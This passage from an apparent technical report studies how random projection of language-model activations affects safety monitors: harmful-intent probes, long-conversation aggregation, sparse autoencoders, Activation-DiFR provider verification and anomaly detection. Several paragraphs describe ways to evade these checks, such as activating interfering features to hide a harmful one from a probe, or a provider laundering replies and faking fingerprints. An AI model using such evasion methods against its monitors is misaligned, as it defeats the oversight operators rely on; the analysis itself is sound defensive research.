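If the feature occurs on one token in 100,000, a million tokens contain ten cases. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the original probe finds nearly all ten and raises about 100 false alarms, which a reviewer could work through. The probe on 256 numbers also raises about 100 false alarms but finds only 0.17 cases on average, or one for every 590 flags. Using this second probe to select tokens for a more careful check wouldn't help much, since catching 90% of the cases would mean passing on 38% of all harmless tokens.

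Stronger features are much easier to detect. If the rare feature were three times as strong as the others, the separation at m = 256 would be 4.8, and the probe would catch 86% of cases at 1 false alarm in 10,000. At five times the strength, it would catch practically all of them. A random projection to 256 numbers is therefore a reasonable way to archive strong rare features, but a poor way to archive those no stronger than the features around them.

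### Measured detection at low false-alarm rates

These figures come from a simplified model with random directions and normal noise. Measurements on real models also show that detection can differ greatly between methods with similar AUROCs, although none of these measurements involve compression. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests on 12 small models, most with about a billion parameters or fewer, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. A probe optimised for ranking had a mean AUROC of 0.982 and caught 80% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. A simple mean-difference probe had an AUROC of 0.975 and caught 71%. A dedicated 9-billion-parameter safety classifier had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30%.

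For those three AUROCs, normal score distributions with equal spread would imply detection rates of 74%, 67% and 45%. These are slightly below the measured rates for the two probes and far above the measured rate for the classifier. So an operator can't safely calculate performance at a low false-alarm rate from an AUROC, and errors in the assumed shape of the distribution probably matter more at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 than at 1 in 100.

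One of Llorente-Saguer's transfer tests had an even larger gap. A probe trained on the base version of Gemma-3 and applied to the instruction-tuned version had an AUROC of 0.922, modestly below the 0.979 of a probe trained on the tuned version itself. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, its detection rate was 17.5%, compared with 75% for the probe trained on the tuned version.

Confirming a very low false-alarm rate takes a lot of harmless data. An operator who sees no false alarms in 30,000 independent harmless examples can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. A benchmark with a few hundred harmless prompts can't establish a rate close to that low.

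### Taking the maximum over a long conversation

A monitor usually has to judge a whole conversation, and a harmful feature may be active on only one of its tokens. If the monitor averages scores over 100,000 tokens, a feature of strength 1 on a single token raises the average by 0.00001, far too little to detect even without compression. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but the more tokens there are, the more likely it is that interference produces a high score on at least one of them.

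If interference is independent from token to token in the example with 100 active features, the highest-scoring of 100,000 tokens in a harmless conversation typically scores 0.68 on full activations, below the 1 that the feature itself contributes. After projection to 256 numbers, the highest score is typically 2.7, well above that of a typical token with the feature.

For a monitor to raise false alarms in only 1 in 10,000 conversations of 100,000 tokens each, the rate per token must be about one in a billion, which requires a threshold of 6 standard deviations. At that threshold, a probe on full activations still catches 66% of conversations that contain the feature once, but a probe on activations projected to 256 dimensions does no better than chance. Neighbouring tokens share context, so the 100,000 tokens may behave more like 1,000 independent ones. That would allow a lower threshold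 and raise detection on full activations to 89%, but detection on projected activations would remain close to zero.

Detection improves if the feature stays active for several tokens in a row. Suppose it lasts for 10 tokens and the monitor averages the scores in every 10-token window before taking the maximum. If interference is independent across tokens, this raises the separation at m = 256 from 1.6 to 5.1 and detection to about 17%. If the feature lasts for 20 tokens and the window is also 20 tokens, detection would be 88%. The real gain would be smaller, because some interfering features also persist from one token to the next.

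Kramár and colleagues measured how well different ways of combining scores perform on long prompts to Gemini. They made harmless long prompts, averaging over 900,000 tokens, by adding code repositories to ordinary coding requests. They made the attacks by placing a harmful request before, after or between such repositories. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, and set the thresholds on short prompts too. All the probes read full activations.

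| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Sum of the maxima of 20 learned scores | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Maximum over ten-token windows, weighted by attention | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Average weighted by attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

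The first two probes diluted the harmful request, while the third and fourth often raised false alarms on extreme scores from harmless tokens. Setting the threshold on short prompts makes these false alarms more common on long ones. If a probe that takes the maximum score over tokens has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 on prompts of 1,000 independent tokens, its rate at the same threshold will be about 9% on prompts of 900,000. The window probe avoided both problems fairly well, probably because a written request affects many consecutive tokens. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

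How a monitor combines tokens also limits what an operator can do with an archive. Because projection is linear, averaging projected activations gives the same result as projecting their average. Llorente-Saguer's main probes instead take the maximum of each coordinate over all tokens. An operator can't compute those maxima from projected activations and would have to take them before projecting.

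### Linear and non-linear decoding

Interference matters so much here because a linear probe, unlike a more elaborate decoder, cannot check whether other features explain its score. Suppose there is a third feature with direction (0, 1), alongside the first two with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (0.6, 0.8) could come from the second feature alone at strength 1, or from the first at 0.6 and the third at 0.8. If few features are usually active at once, the single-feature explanation is more likely. A standard decoding method picks the explanation with the smallest total strength, here 1 rather than 1.4, and so correctly treats the first feature as off. The field of compressed sensing studies when such methods succeed.

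Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, compare the two kinds of decoding. They assume that an activation is a sum of feature directions multiplied by strengths, that there are M possible features, and that at most k are active at once. A linear decoder has one probe per feature and must recover every strength to within a fixed error ε, for every possible combination of k features. Leaving out constants that depend on ε, the number of dimensions required is

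- for non-linear decoding, at most k log(M/k);
- for linear decoding, at least (k²/log k) log(M/k) and at most k² log M.

The upper bound for linear decoding comes from choosing M directions whose dot products are all below ε/k. The total error then stays below ε even if all k active features interfere in the same direction. Random directions meet the ε/k limit if there are enough dimensions.

The proof of the lower bound on d uses an M-by-M table of every probe's response to every feature, with entries close to 1 on the diagonal. The table's rank can't exceed the number of dimensions d. Noga Alon proved that a table with 1s on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if d is too small, every large group of features contains a pair with interference above ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that there are enough such pairs for at least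 one probe to receive this much interference from at least 2k features. At least k of those features push the probe's score in the same direction, so its error exceeds ε when they are active together.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to a million features, of which 100 are active. Ignoring constants, non-linear decoding needs about 920 dimensions and linear decoding needs about 20,000. An activation with 4,096 dimensions falls between the two. Projecting it to 256 dimensions gives every feature a new direction in the smaller space, so the same formulas apply, and 256 is below both requirements.

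The linear bound is stricter than most monitors need, because it covers the worst possible combination of features. With the constants in Garg and colleagues' proof, guaranteeing errors below 0.5 in this example takes more than two million dimensions. Yet in the random-direction example above, 4,096 dimensions were enough to catch 99.6% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. Interference from a typical combination partly cancels and grows only with √k, so the number of dimensions needed for a given detection rate grows with k rather than k². Catching 99% of cases at that false-alarm rate takes about 37 dimensions per active feature, or 3,700 for k = 100, which still leaves almost no room for compression.

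The worst case could matter if an attacker can influence which other features are active. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the 100 that interfere most negatively with a given probe would together lower its score by about 6, more than enough to hide a feature of strength 1. Finding text that activates those features together may be impossible, but nothing in the probe itself prevents this attack.

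### What sparse autoencoders recover

The sparse autoencoder (SAE), the tool Kazei used to find a refusal feature, has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies the activation by a large matrix, often with tens of thousands of rows, adds an offset to each result and sets most of the results to zero. The remaining numbers are the strengths of the active features. The decoder has a dictionary with one direction per feature and reconstructs the activation by adding up the active directions. Training adjusts both parts to make the reconstruction accurate with few active features. Because the encoder is non-linear, an SAE might seem able to avoid the limits on linear probes.

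The simplest encoders compute each feature's output from only its own score, an offset and a function that never decreases. They can separate active from inactive cases only when a linear probe with a threshold can too, so Garg and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies. This covers the original SAE design but not TopK, a variant that keeps only the k highest scores, which makes each feature's output depend on the other features' scores. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves a related result, that a single-pass encoder can't correctly decode every sparse combination when there are more features than dimensions. Methods that refine their answer over many steps can come close, but they take more computation for each activation.

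Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested such a method on artificial data whose true dictionary they knew. Given that dictionary, the method classified about 97% of unfamiliar combinations of features correctly, even with 10,000 features. When it had to learn the dictionary, it did badly if there were many features. Replacing an SAE's encoder with the slower method didn't help either, because the SAE's dictionary was wrong. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the slower method with its own learned dictionary averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight text-classification tasks, compared with 95.6% for a linear probe on the activations and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. The tasks covered common topics such as professions and product reviews, so they don't test whether the method finds rare features.

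An operator could try the same approach on projected activations. In *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, Matena and Raffel (2023) used compressed sensing to approximately reverse random projections of parameter-space directions that they expected to be mostly zeros. An activation isn't mostly zeros in its own coordinates, so the operator would first need a dictionary in which it is sparse, and would then multiply that dictionary by R. The dictionary could come from full activations; training one on projected activations raises separate problems. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations, decoding began to work at about 2k ln(M/k) dimensions, where k of the M features are active. With a million features, 256 dimensions would be enough for only about 11 active ones. Decoding 100 active features would take about 1,840 dimensions,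 so 2,048 might be enough with a perfect dictionary, but 256 would not.

Rare features are the hardest to get into an SAE's dictionary. Leaving out a feature that appears on a fraction p of tokens with strength a increases the SAE's average squared error by roughly pa², almost the same quantity that determines whether PCA keeps the feature. Leaving out a feature of strength 5 that appears on one token in 100,000 therefore adds about 40 times less error than leaving out one of strength 1 that appears on one token in 100.

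*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports this bias in 100-dimensional artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000, with 20 features active on average. Four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all among the most frequent, while TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9%, so uneven frequencies seem to have been the main obstacle for TopK. The other three failed even with equal frequencies.

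Korznikov and colleagues also compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose dictionary directions had to stay within a cosine of 0.8 of their random starting points. A single feature from the constrained SAEs could identify concepts such as sentiment or programming language with an average accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained SAEs. This small gap is limited evidence against training, because a cosine of 0.8 still lets training determine over a third of each direction's squared length. But in one setting, one type of SAE with completely random, fixed directions matched its fully trained version at 0.70. Among tens of thousands of directions, some will correlate with almost any common concept by chance. Good scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has a dedicated feature for a rare danger.

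*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison with ordinary probes, using 113 classification datasets and activations from Gemma-2-9B. The researchers trained probes on the SAE features that differed most between the two classes, added these to a set of five ordinary methods, and used validation data to pick the best method for each task. They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding the SAE probes produced no meaningful average improvement at any level of imbalance, or when training examples were scarce. These results give no reason to expect an advantage on rare features, but they don't rule one out, because even the rarest class was 5,000 times as common as a feature that appears on one token in 100,000, and the researchers measured AUROC rather than detection at a low false-alarm rate.

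Larger SAEs may recover rarer features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, as dictionaries grow, they recover features in order of prevalence in the training data. They tested some consequences on two text-embedding models, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had matches in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, while at most 15% of PCA components from the same datasets matched, and usually none did. An SAE dictionary may therefore transfer to new kinds of traffic better than a PCA basis. But an operator who stored only an SAE's active features would lose most of the signal from any danger too rare for the dictionary to include.

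## Comparing activations with a reference run

Even 256 projected numbers may be too few to detect a weak signal in a single activation. With a second run of the same model on the same text for comparison, a handful of numbers can be enough to detect small changes in how the first run was carried out. So far, the main use of this comparison is checking whether a company that serves a model runs the version it advertises. A provider can save money by quantizing the model (storing its numbers with fewer bits), and customers may not notice a difference in the replies.

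### How Activation-DiFR works

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes Activation-DiFR, a method named for "divergence from reference". The provider and an outside verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random orthogonal matrix R with m rows. As the provider writes a reply, it computes Rx from the activation x at some or all of the tokens, and sends the results with the text as a fingerprint. The verifier then runs its own trusted copy of the model on the prompt and reply to get an activation y for each of the same tokens, and computes the distance |Rx − Ry|. The verifier's run is typically three to five times faster than writing the reply, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

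The verifier caps extreme distances, averages the rest over several tokens and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold using runs known to be honest, since rounding makes even honest runs differ slightly.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 2,000 chat prompts and replies of up to 512 tokens. The honest runs used Nvidia A100 or H200 graphics processors, alone or in groups of four, and either vLLM or HuggingFace software. The deliberate misconfigurations included quantizing the model weights to 4 bits, sampling at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and choosing tokens with the wrong random seed. Another misconfiguration quantized only the cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, to the 8-bit format FP8.

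### Detecting quantized models

The next table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model whose honest runs differed most. The columns marked "below 1%" cover only false-alarm rates under 1% and are scaled so that chance is still 0.5.

| Tokens averaged | 4-bit weights, AUROC | 4-bit weights, below 1% | FP8 cache, AUROC | FP8 cache, below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.666 | 0.921 | 0.512 |
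| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.984 | 0.700 |
| 8 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.998 | 0.929 |
| 16 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.998 |

Two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUROC above 0.999, but reliable detection at low false-alarm rates takes about four. Detecting the FP8 cache takes 16 to 20 tokens. These tokens came from random positions across many replies, so consecutive tokens from a single reply might provide less independent evidence.

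The ordinary AUROC is misleading here. A wrong sampling seed changes which tokens the provider picks but not how the model computes their activations, so Activation-DiFR should not detect it. Yet the AUROC for a wrong seed was about 0.85 from a single token, probably because the honest runs came from several hardware setups while each misconfigured provider used only one, which let the classifier partly distinguish the setups. The AUROC of 0.92 for the FP8 cache from one token is therefore weaker evidence of detection than it appears. When restricted to false-alarm rates below 1%, the AUROC for the wrong seed was about 0.51, close to chance.

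The main alternative is TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues published earlier in 2025. For each token it checks, TOPLOC records the positions and values of the largest numbers in the final layer's activation (128 by default) and encodes them as a polynomial to save space. The verifier compares them with its own run. Karvonen and colleagues compared how many bytes per token each method needs to detect the FP8 cache with an AUROC of 0.999 at false-alarm rates below 1%.

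| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, both sides on H200 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, both sides on H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100, verifier on H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

Part of the advantage probably comes from not having to send positions, since both sides already have R. The data sizes assume one byte per number, and sending the fingerprints in bfloat16 would double their size.

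These byte counts, which are averages over windows of 32 tokens, also show how small m can be. The researchers tried powers of two from 1 to 64 for m. In the hardest setting, 7.25 bytes per token is 232 numbers per window, which must mean m = 8 on 29 of the 32 tokens. Lowering the target to 0.95 takes only m = 2 on 23 tokens. Raising it to 0.9999 takes 960 numbers, either m = 32 on 30 tokens or m = 64 on 15. On Llama-3.1-8B, m = 8 was enough to detect the FP8 cache from roughly four tokens.

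With matched hardware, 0.28 bytes per token was enough for Qwen3-30B-A3B. This is nine numbers per window, from one random projection (m = 1) at each of nine tokens. But in Heidari and colleagues' evaluation-awareness study, a single random direction was no better than chance.

### Why so few dimensions suffice

Both runs process the same text, so the text's contribution to the activations cancels in R(x − y), leaving only the difference between the runs. The distance guarantee makes the projection's error proportional to the length of that difference rather than to the much greater length of the activation.

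Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that activations have length 100 and typically lie 30 from their average. Suppose also that honest runs differ by 1 and a quantized model differs from the reference by 2. Without a reference run, the verifier would have to detect a change of length 2 among ordinary variation of length 30, whereas with one it only has to tell a distance of 2 from a distance of 1. The table shows how well it could distinguish these two distances using a single token, calculated for a Gaussian R and differences that point in many unrelated directions.

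| m | Typical error in squared distance | AUROC | Caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.80 | 32% |
| 8 | 50% | 0.97 | 76% |
| 32 | 25% | 0.9999 | 99.8% |

Averaging over tokens makes up for a small m. Under the same assumptions, the average squared distance over n tokens is as accurate as the squared distance for one token with nm projected numbers, so four tokens at m = 8 do as well as one token at m = 32. In practice, the differences also vary in size from token to token. Adding tokens averages out this variation, which adding rows to R can't do. This may be why the most efficient settings use many tokens with only a few projected numbers for each.

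Averaging doesn't help if a misconfiguration shifts every activation in the same direction and R happens to shrink that direction. At m = 2, R has about a 10% chance of keeping less than a tenth of the expected squared length along a given direction. At m = 8, the chance is below 0.1%. The two sides could also avoid the problem by changing the seed periodically.

Developers can also use paired comparisons to catch software errors. Khatri's Undercurrent library has a release test that runs the same small models under vLLM and HuggingFace and requires their activations to match within 0.1%. Reading the wrong part of a layer's output would produce an error of about 100%, so this test doesn't need to be very sensitive.

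A short fingerprint can show that a model has changed, but not what has changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared full activations from models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The differences on the first few tokens of random text were enough to reveal the subject. An investigator with only eight projected numbers would have little chance of identifying it.

### When honest runs disagree

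The method works best when the verifier can reproduce the provider's setup. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the cost rose about 26-fold when the provider and verifier used different processors. HuggingFace runs of this model differed even more from the vLLM reference. The tokens they would choose differed from the reference about as much as those from runs with an FP8 cache, so Karvonen and colleagues left the HuggingFace runs out of the main honest set. When these runs were included, the FP8 cache became hard to distinguish from honest operation. The results for this model therefore depend partly on which differences are accepted as honest.

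Software updates can have similar effects. Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that activations in Qwen2.5-7B changed by 1% to 5% between two versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its processors. If a verifier accepts differences that large, smaller deliberate changes could go unnoticed. Cankaya argues that statistical checks such as DiFR can limit the room for covert computation but not eliminate it.

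But the differences are not random. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that rounding leaves traces in a model's replies that identify the serving software, attention method and processor, with perfect accuracy at temperature zero. Cankaya found that repeated runs were bit-for-bit identical when the processor type, software, weights, division of work between processors and batch size stayed the same. The only exceptions were some integer-quantized models whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote an emulator for ordinary processors that exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values checked in an attention block.

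If the provider records these conditions, the verifier can demand an exact match. Cankaya suggests using either a cryptographic hash of one late activation or a projection like the one in Activation-DiFR. A hash seems better when the records are complete, because any difference changes it. A projection also shows roughly how large a difference is, which would help if some records were missing.

None of these later papers repeats the Activation-DiFR experiments, so the detection figures rest on the original study.

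### What a match leaves open

A match shows that the reference model produces these activations on this text, but not that it generated the text. A provider could produce a reply by any means, run the correct model over it and send matching fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would save the provider nothing, because it would still have to run the full model. That seems too strong, since processing a finished reply is several times faster than generating one. A provider could have a small model generate the reply and use the advertised model only to process it. Song (2026) calls this "laundering" in *FlashProve-Next* and wants a verification system to count every token that breaks the advertised model's sampling rule as a violation. If all the tokens comply, Song regards the method as legitimate speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts tokens and the full model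 checks them.

Checking how the provider chose the tokens requires a separate test. In Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR, the provider and verifier share the sampling seed, so the verifier can recompute which token the provider should have picked. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected a wrong seed almost perfectly from 100 tokens. It is much less sensitive to quantization, because the quantized model usually picks the same tokens, and it needed between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens to detect the FP8 cache reliably. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both tests when the stakes are high.

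Both sides must also use the random numbers in exactly the same way. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that some software, such as Ollama, doesn't draw a random number when only one token is eligible. If the verifier does draw one, its later random numbers will no longer line up with the software's.

The experiments covered providers that report their real activations. A dishonest provider might instead run a quantized model and train a small network to predict the full model's fingerprint. This would be easier with m = 8 and a fixed R than with a new R for every request, which would in effect require predicting the whole activation. *Training Witnesses* (2026), which uses projections to check training runs, assumes that a cheater may hide every change in the projection's null space and relies on random direct checks as a second defence. *TensorCommitments*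 (2026) considers attackers who change the prompt while preserving the final-layer fingerprint.

The verifier needs the model's weights and the full prompt, so customers of closed models can't use Activation-DiFR themselves. Song's alternative is a cryptographic proof that reveals neither, but generating one for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds on a GPU. Even for open models, the provider has to cooperate by computing the fingerprints, a limitation that *From Models to Services* (2026) also notes for TOPLOC.

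A match does not show whether the content is safe. An honest provider's fingerprints will match the reference equally well whether the advertised model helps a user plan a cyberattack or gives them a cake recipe. But the verifier has full activations from its own run, so it can apply any safety probe to them without the losses that projection causes. The verifier uses the fingerprint to confirm that these activations are close to the ones the provider's model computed.

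## Detecting unusual activations without labels

Operators often have only a large sample of ordinary traffic, with no reference run and no labelled examples of the behaviour they want to detect. A detector can still score each new activation by how far it departs from that sample. This requires few assumptions about the danger. Backdoor detection, by contrast, typically assumes that a rare word or pattern in the input triggers the bad behaviour, according to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025). However, a detector without labels flags anything new, including harmless prompts on subjects missing from the sample.

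Three common detectors score an activation by its distance to the nearest ordinary activations, its Mahalanobis distance from the average, or the residual that PCA leaves unexplained. A random projection to 256 numbers largely preserves the nearest-neighbour distance. In the example below, it weakens the other two detectors by a factor of four to five, and a projection to 32 numbers disables them.

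### Distance to the nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour detector stores a sample of ordinary activations. For each new activation, it computes the Euclidean distance to every stored one and uses the smallest, or the average of the few smallest, as the score. Activations far from everything in the sample score high, including those in the gaps between clusters. Suppose each activation consisted of two numbers, with cooking conversations clustered around (10, 0) and programming conversations around (−10, 0), each with a spread of 1. An activation at (0, 0) is at the overall average, so a detector that measured distance from the average would rate it as normal. But it lies several units from every stored activation, so the nearest-neighbour detector would flag it.

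This score depends only on Euclidean distances, so the earlier results apply directly. At m = 256, a typical distance changes by about 4%, and an activation twice as far from its neighbours as usual will still stand out. Projection makes the scores too low, because the nearest neighbour afterwards is often one whose distance R happened to shrink. If a million stored activations all lay equally far away in unrelated directions, the nearest would appear about 20% closer than it really is. This affects ordinary and unusual activations alike, so the operator should set a new threshold using projected activations rather than reuse the old one.

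*SUOD* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that runs many outlier detectors on the same data and gives each its own random projection. This speeds up the detectors and makes their errors less alike. An earlier paper on the system, also called *SUOD* (2020), compares compression methods for three detectors that rely on Euclidean distances. Random projections gave better detection than PCA. Keeping a random subset of the original columns gave unstable results and reduced performance on all three datasets. The datasets were general benchmarks, not language-model activations.

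Zhao and colleagues warn that projection may hurt Isolation Forest and HBOS, two detectors that examine one coordinate at a time. A value that is extreme in one coordinate no longer stands out once R has mixed it with thousands of others.

### Mahalanobis distance

For this detector, the operator computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of ordinary activations. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new activation x is

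M² = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

To calculate M², one subtracts the mean from the activation, divides what is left along each principal direction by the usual standard deviation in that direction, and adds up the squares of the results. If ordinary activations are normally distributed, each of the 4,096 squares averages 1, so M² averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096) ≈ 91.

The Mahalanobis score gives the most weight to directions in which activations normally vary least, as *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) shows by writing the score as a sum over principal directions. A single mean and covariance describe activations poorly when they form clusters. One remedy is to give each known class its own mean, with a shared covariance, and score each activation by its distance to the nearest class. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on a detector of this kind and adds a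 term for how much an activation's distances to the different classes vary.

Another variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to the overall average from the distance to the nearest class. It can miss anomalies that an operator wants to detect, because an anomaly in a direction where the classes don't differ raises both distances equally and leaves the relative score unchanged.

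The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma does not guarantee that a random projection R preserves Mahalanobis distances, because it covers only Euclidean distances before rescaling. Once R has mixed high-variance and low-variance directions, rescaling its outputs can only partly separate them.

### The residual left by PCA

The residual detector fits PCA to ordinary activations and keeps the top k directions as the rows of a matrix U. It subtracts the mean from a new activation, removes the component that lies along those k directions, and uses the squared length of the remainder as the score:

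T = |(x − μ) − UᵀU(x − μ)|²

The score T is high when an activation lies far outside the subspace spanned by the top k directions, where activations from ordinary traffic mostly lie. T weights all the remaining directions equally, so unlike the full Mahalanobis distance, it doesn't require the operator to estimate thousands of tiny variances. T doesn't detect unusual combinations of ordinary variations inside the subspace, so operators often combine it with a Mahalanobis distance computed on the top k directions alone.

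### A small shift in a quiet direction

Suppose ordinary activations have a variance of 100 in each of 50 directions and 0.01 in each of the other 4,046, so the standard deviations are 10 and 0.1. An anomaly shifts an activation by 1 along one of the low-variance directions.

Euclidean distance doesn't reveal the shift. The squared distance from the average is typically 5,040, give or take 1,000, and the anomaly adds 1. The nearest-neighbour detector does no better, since even the nearest of a million ordinary activations would be about 60 away.

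The shift is ten standard deviations along the affected direction and adds 1/0.01 = 100 to M². This increase is only 1.1 standard deviations of M², because M² also includes random variation from the other 4,095 directions. The detector has an AUROC of 0.78 and catches 11% of such anomalies at a 1% false-alarm rate.

After projection to 256 dimensions, the loud directions take up 50 of them. The other 206 keep 206/4,046 of the squared Mahalanobis shift, leaving about 5. The standard deviation of M² is √(2 × 256) ≈ 23, so the anomaly raises the score by only 0.22 standard deviations. The AUROC falls to 0.56, and the detector catches 1.8% of anomalies at a 1% false-alarm rate, hardly more than by chance. After projection to 32 dimensions, the loud directions fill the whole space, and the squared shift drops to about 0.02, or 0.002 standard deviations. In both cases, R roughly preserves the shift's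 Euclidean length, which is still about 1 unit.

Much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the direction of the shift. A linear probe trained on labelled examples of this anomaly would have a separation of 10 on full activations. After projection to 256 dimensions, its separation would be √5.1 = 2.3, which gives an AUROC of 0.94. The Mahalanobis detector uses all directions at once, and their combined noise hides what is left of the shift.

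The anomaly has no component along the top 50 principal components, so it shows up only in the residual. For ordinary activations, the residual statistic T averages 40.5 with a standard deviation of 0.9, and the anomaly raises it by 1, or 1.1 standard deviations. This is as good as the full Mahalanobis distance. If the operator first projects to 256 dimensions and then computes the residual beyond the top 50 components of the projected data, the increase is only 0.24 standard deviations. At 32 dimensions there is no residual, because the projected data has fewer than 50 components.

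M² grows with the square of the shift, so somewhat larger anomalies are much easier to detect. A shift must be 1.6 units long to raise the score by three standard deviations on full activations, and 3.7 units long after projection to 256 dimensions. When noise is equal in all directions, projection increases the smallest detectable shift by a factor of (d/m)^¼. At m = 256 this factor is 2, compared with 4 for a retrained linear probe. Label-free detection therefore loses a smaller share of its sensitivity than the probe does, but it is much less sensitive to begin with.

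The operator can also recover the signal by averaging if an anomaly persists over several tokens. If the activations shift in the same direction on 16 tokens and the noise is independent across them, averaging the 16 projected activations before computing M² raises the shift in M² from 0.22 to 3.6 standard deviations. Averaging the 16 M² scores instead raises it only to 0.9.

### Removing loud directions before projecting

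An operator can keep the highest-variance directions from masking the rest by removing them before the projection. The operator fits PCA to ordinary activations, takes the 50 highest-variance directions as the rows of U, subtracts each activation's component along them, and multiplies the remainder by R. The last two steps combine into a single matrix, R(I − UᵀU), so capturing an activation still takes one multiplication by a 256-by-4,096 matrix.

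The table shows how far the anomaly raises each score, in standard deviations of that score.

| Detector | Full activations | m = 256 | m = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the average | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.1 | 0.22 | 0.002 |
| Residual beyond 50 components | 1.1 | 0.24 | – |
| Mahalanobis distance, loud directions removed first | 1.1 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

Removing the loud directions helps little at m = 256, because the 50 loud directions take up only 50 of the 256 projected dimensions. Removing them helps much more when they outnumber the projected dimensions. With 300 loud directions, a plain projection to 256 dimensions reduces the squared Mahalanobis shift from 100 to about 0.06, while removing them first keeps about 6.7. The operator can also remove loud directions from an archive after projecting it, by applying R to them and removing the resulting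 directions, but only if there are fewer of them than projected dimensions.

The projection itself causes the remaining loss. Even if the operator rescales every direction to the same spread before projecting, the anomaly raises the score by only 0.28 standard deviations.

The operator can avoid this loss by computing T when capturing the activation and storing that one number alongside the projection. The archive then keeps the full 1.1 standard deviations. Also storing the 50 loud coordinates covers anomalies in the loud directions. An archive of 256 numbers could therefore consist of 50 loud coordinates, the residual T and 205 random projections of the remainder. The operator could still use the projections to train probes later, and could use T to flag activations for closer inspection. However, T doesn't show an anomaly's direction, and the operator can't recompute it for a different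 U after the full activation is discarded.

This design gives up part of the appeal of a random projection, because U comes from data and goes out of date when the traffic changes. U is fairly easy to find in the example, because the loud directions have 10,000 times the variance of the others, and a few thousand activations would locate them accurately.

The number of loud directions in a real model depends on the layer. *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) found that the effective rank of activations (total variance over largest variance) varied substantially with depth in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, both of which have activations of 4,096 numbers. In the example, the effective rank is about 50, which matches the number of loud directions, but it can be a poor guide. For instance, 300 directions with a variance of 100 and one with a variance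 of 10,000 have an effective rank of only 4. An operator should look at the whole list of variances before choosing how many directions to remove.

### Guarantees for compressed anomaly scores

In *Efficient Anomaly Detection via Matrix Sketching*, Sharan, Gopalan and Wieder (2018) prove how well compressed data can reproduce two scores, the PCA residual and the Mahalanobis distance within the top k directions. They use only the top k directions for the Mahalanobis distance because the full distance is highly sensitive to the directions with the least variance, while real data often has most of its signal in the top ones. Their theorems assume a clear gap in variance after the k-th direction, as in the example with k = 50.

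Their strongest guarantee applies when the operator compresses the sample of ordinary traffic but not the activations to be scored. The operator condenses the sample into a sketch, which is a small number of full-length rows, and estimates the top k directions from it. For every activation, the error in the residual is then at most ε times the activation's squared length. The number of rows needed depends on k, ε and the gap in variance, but not on d.

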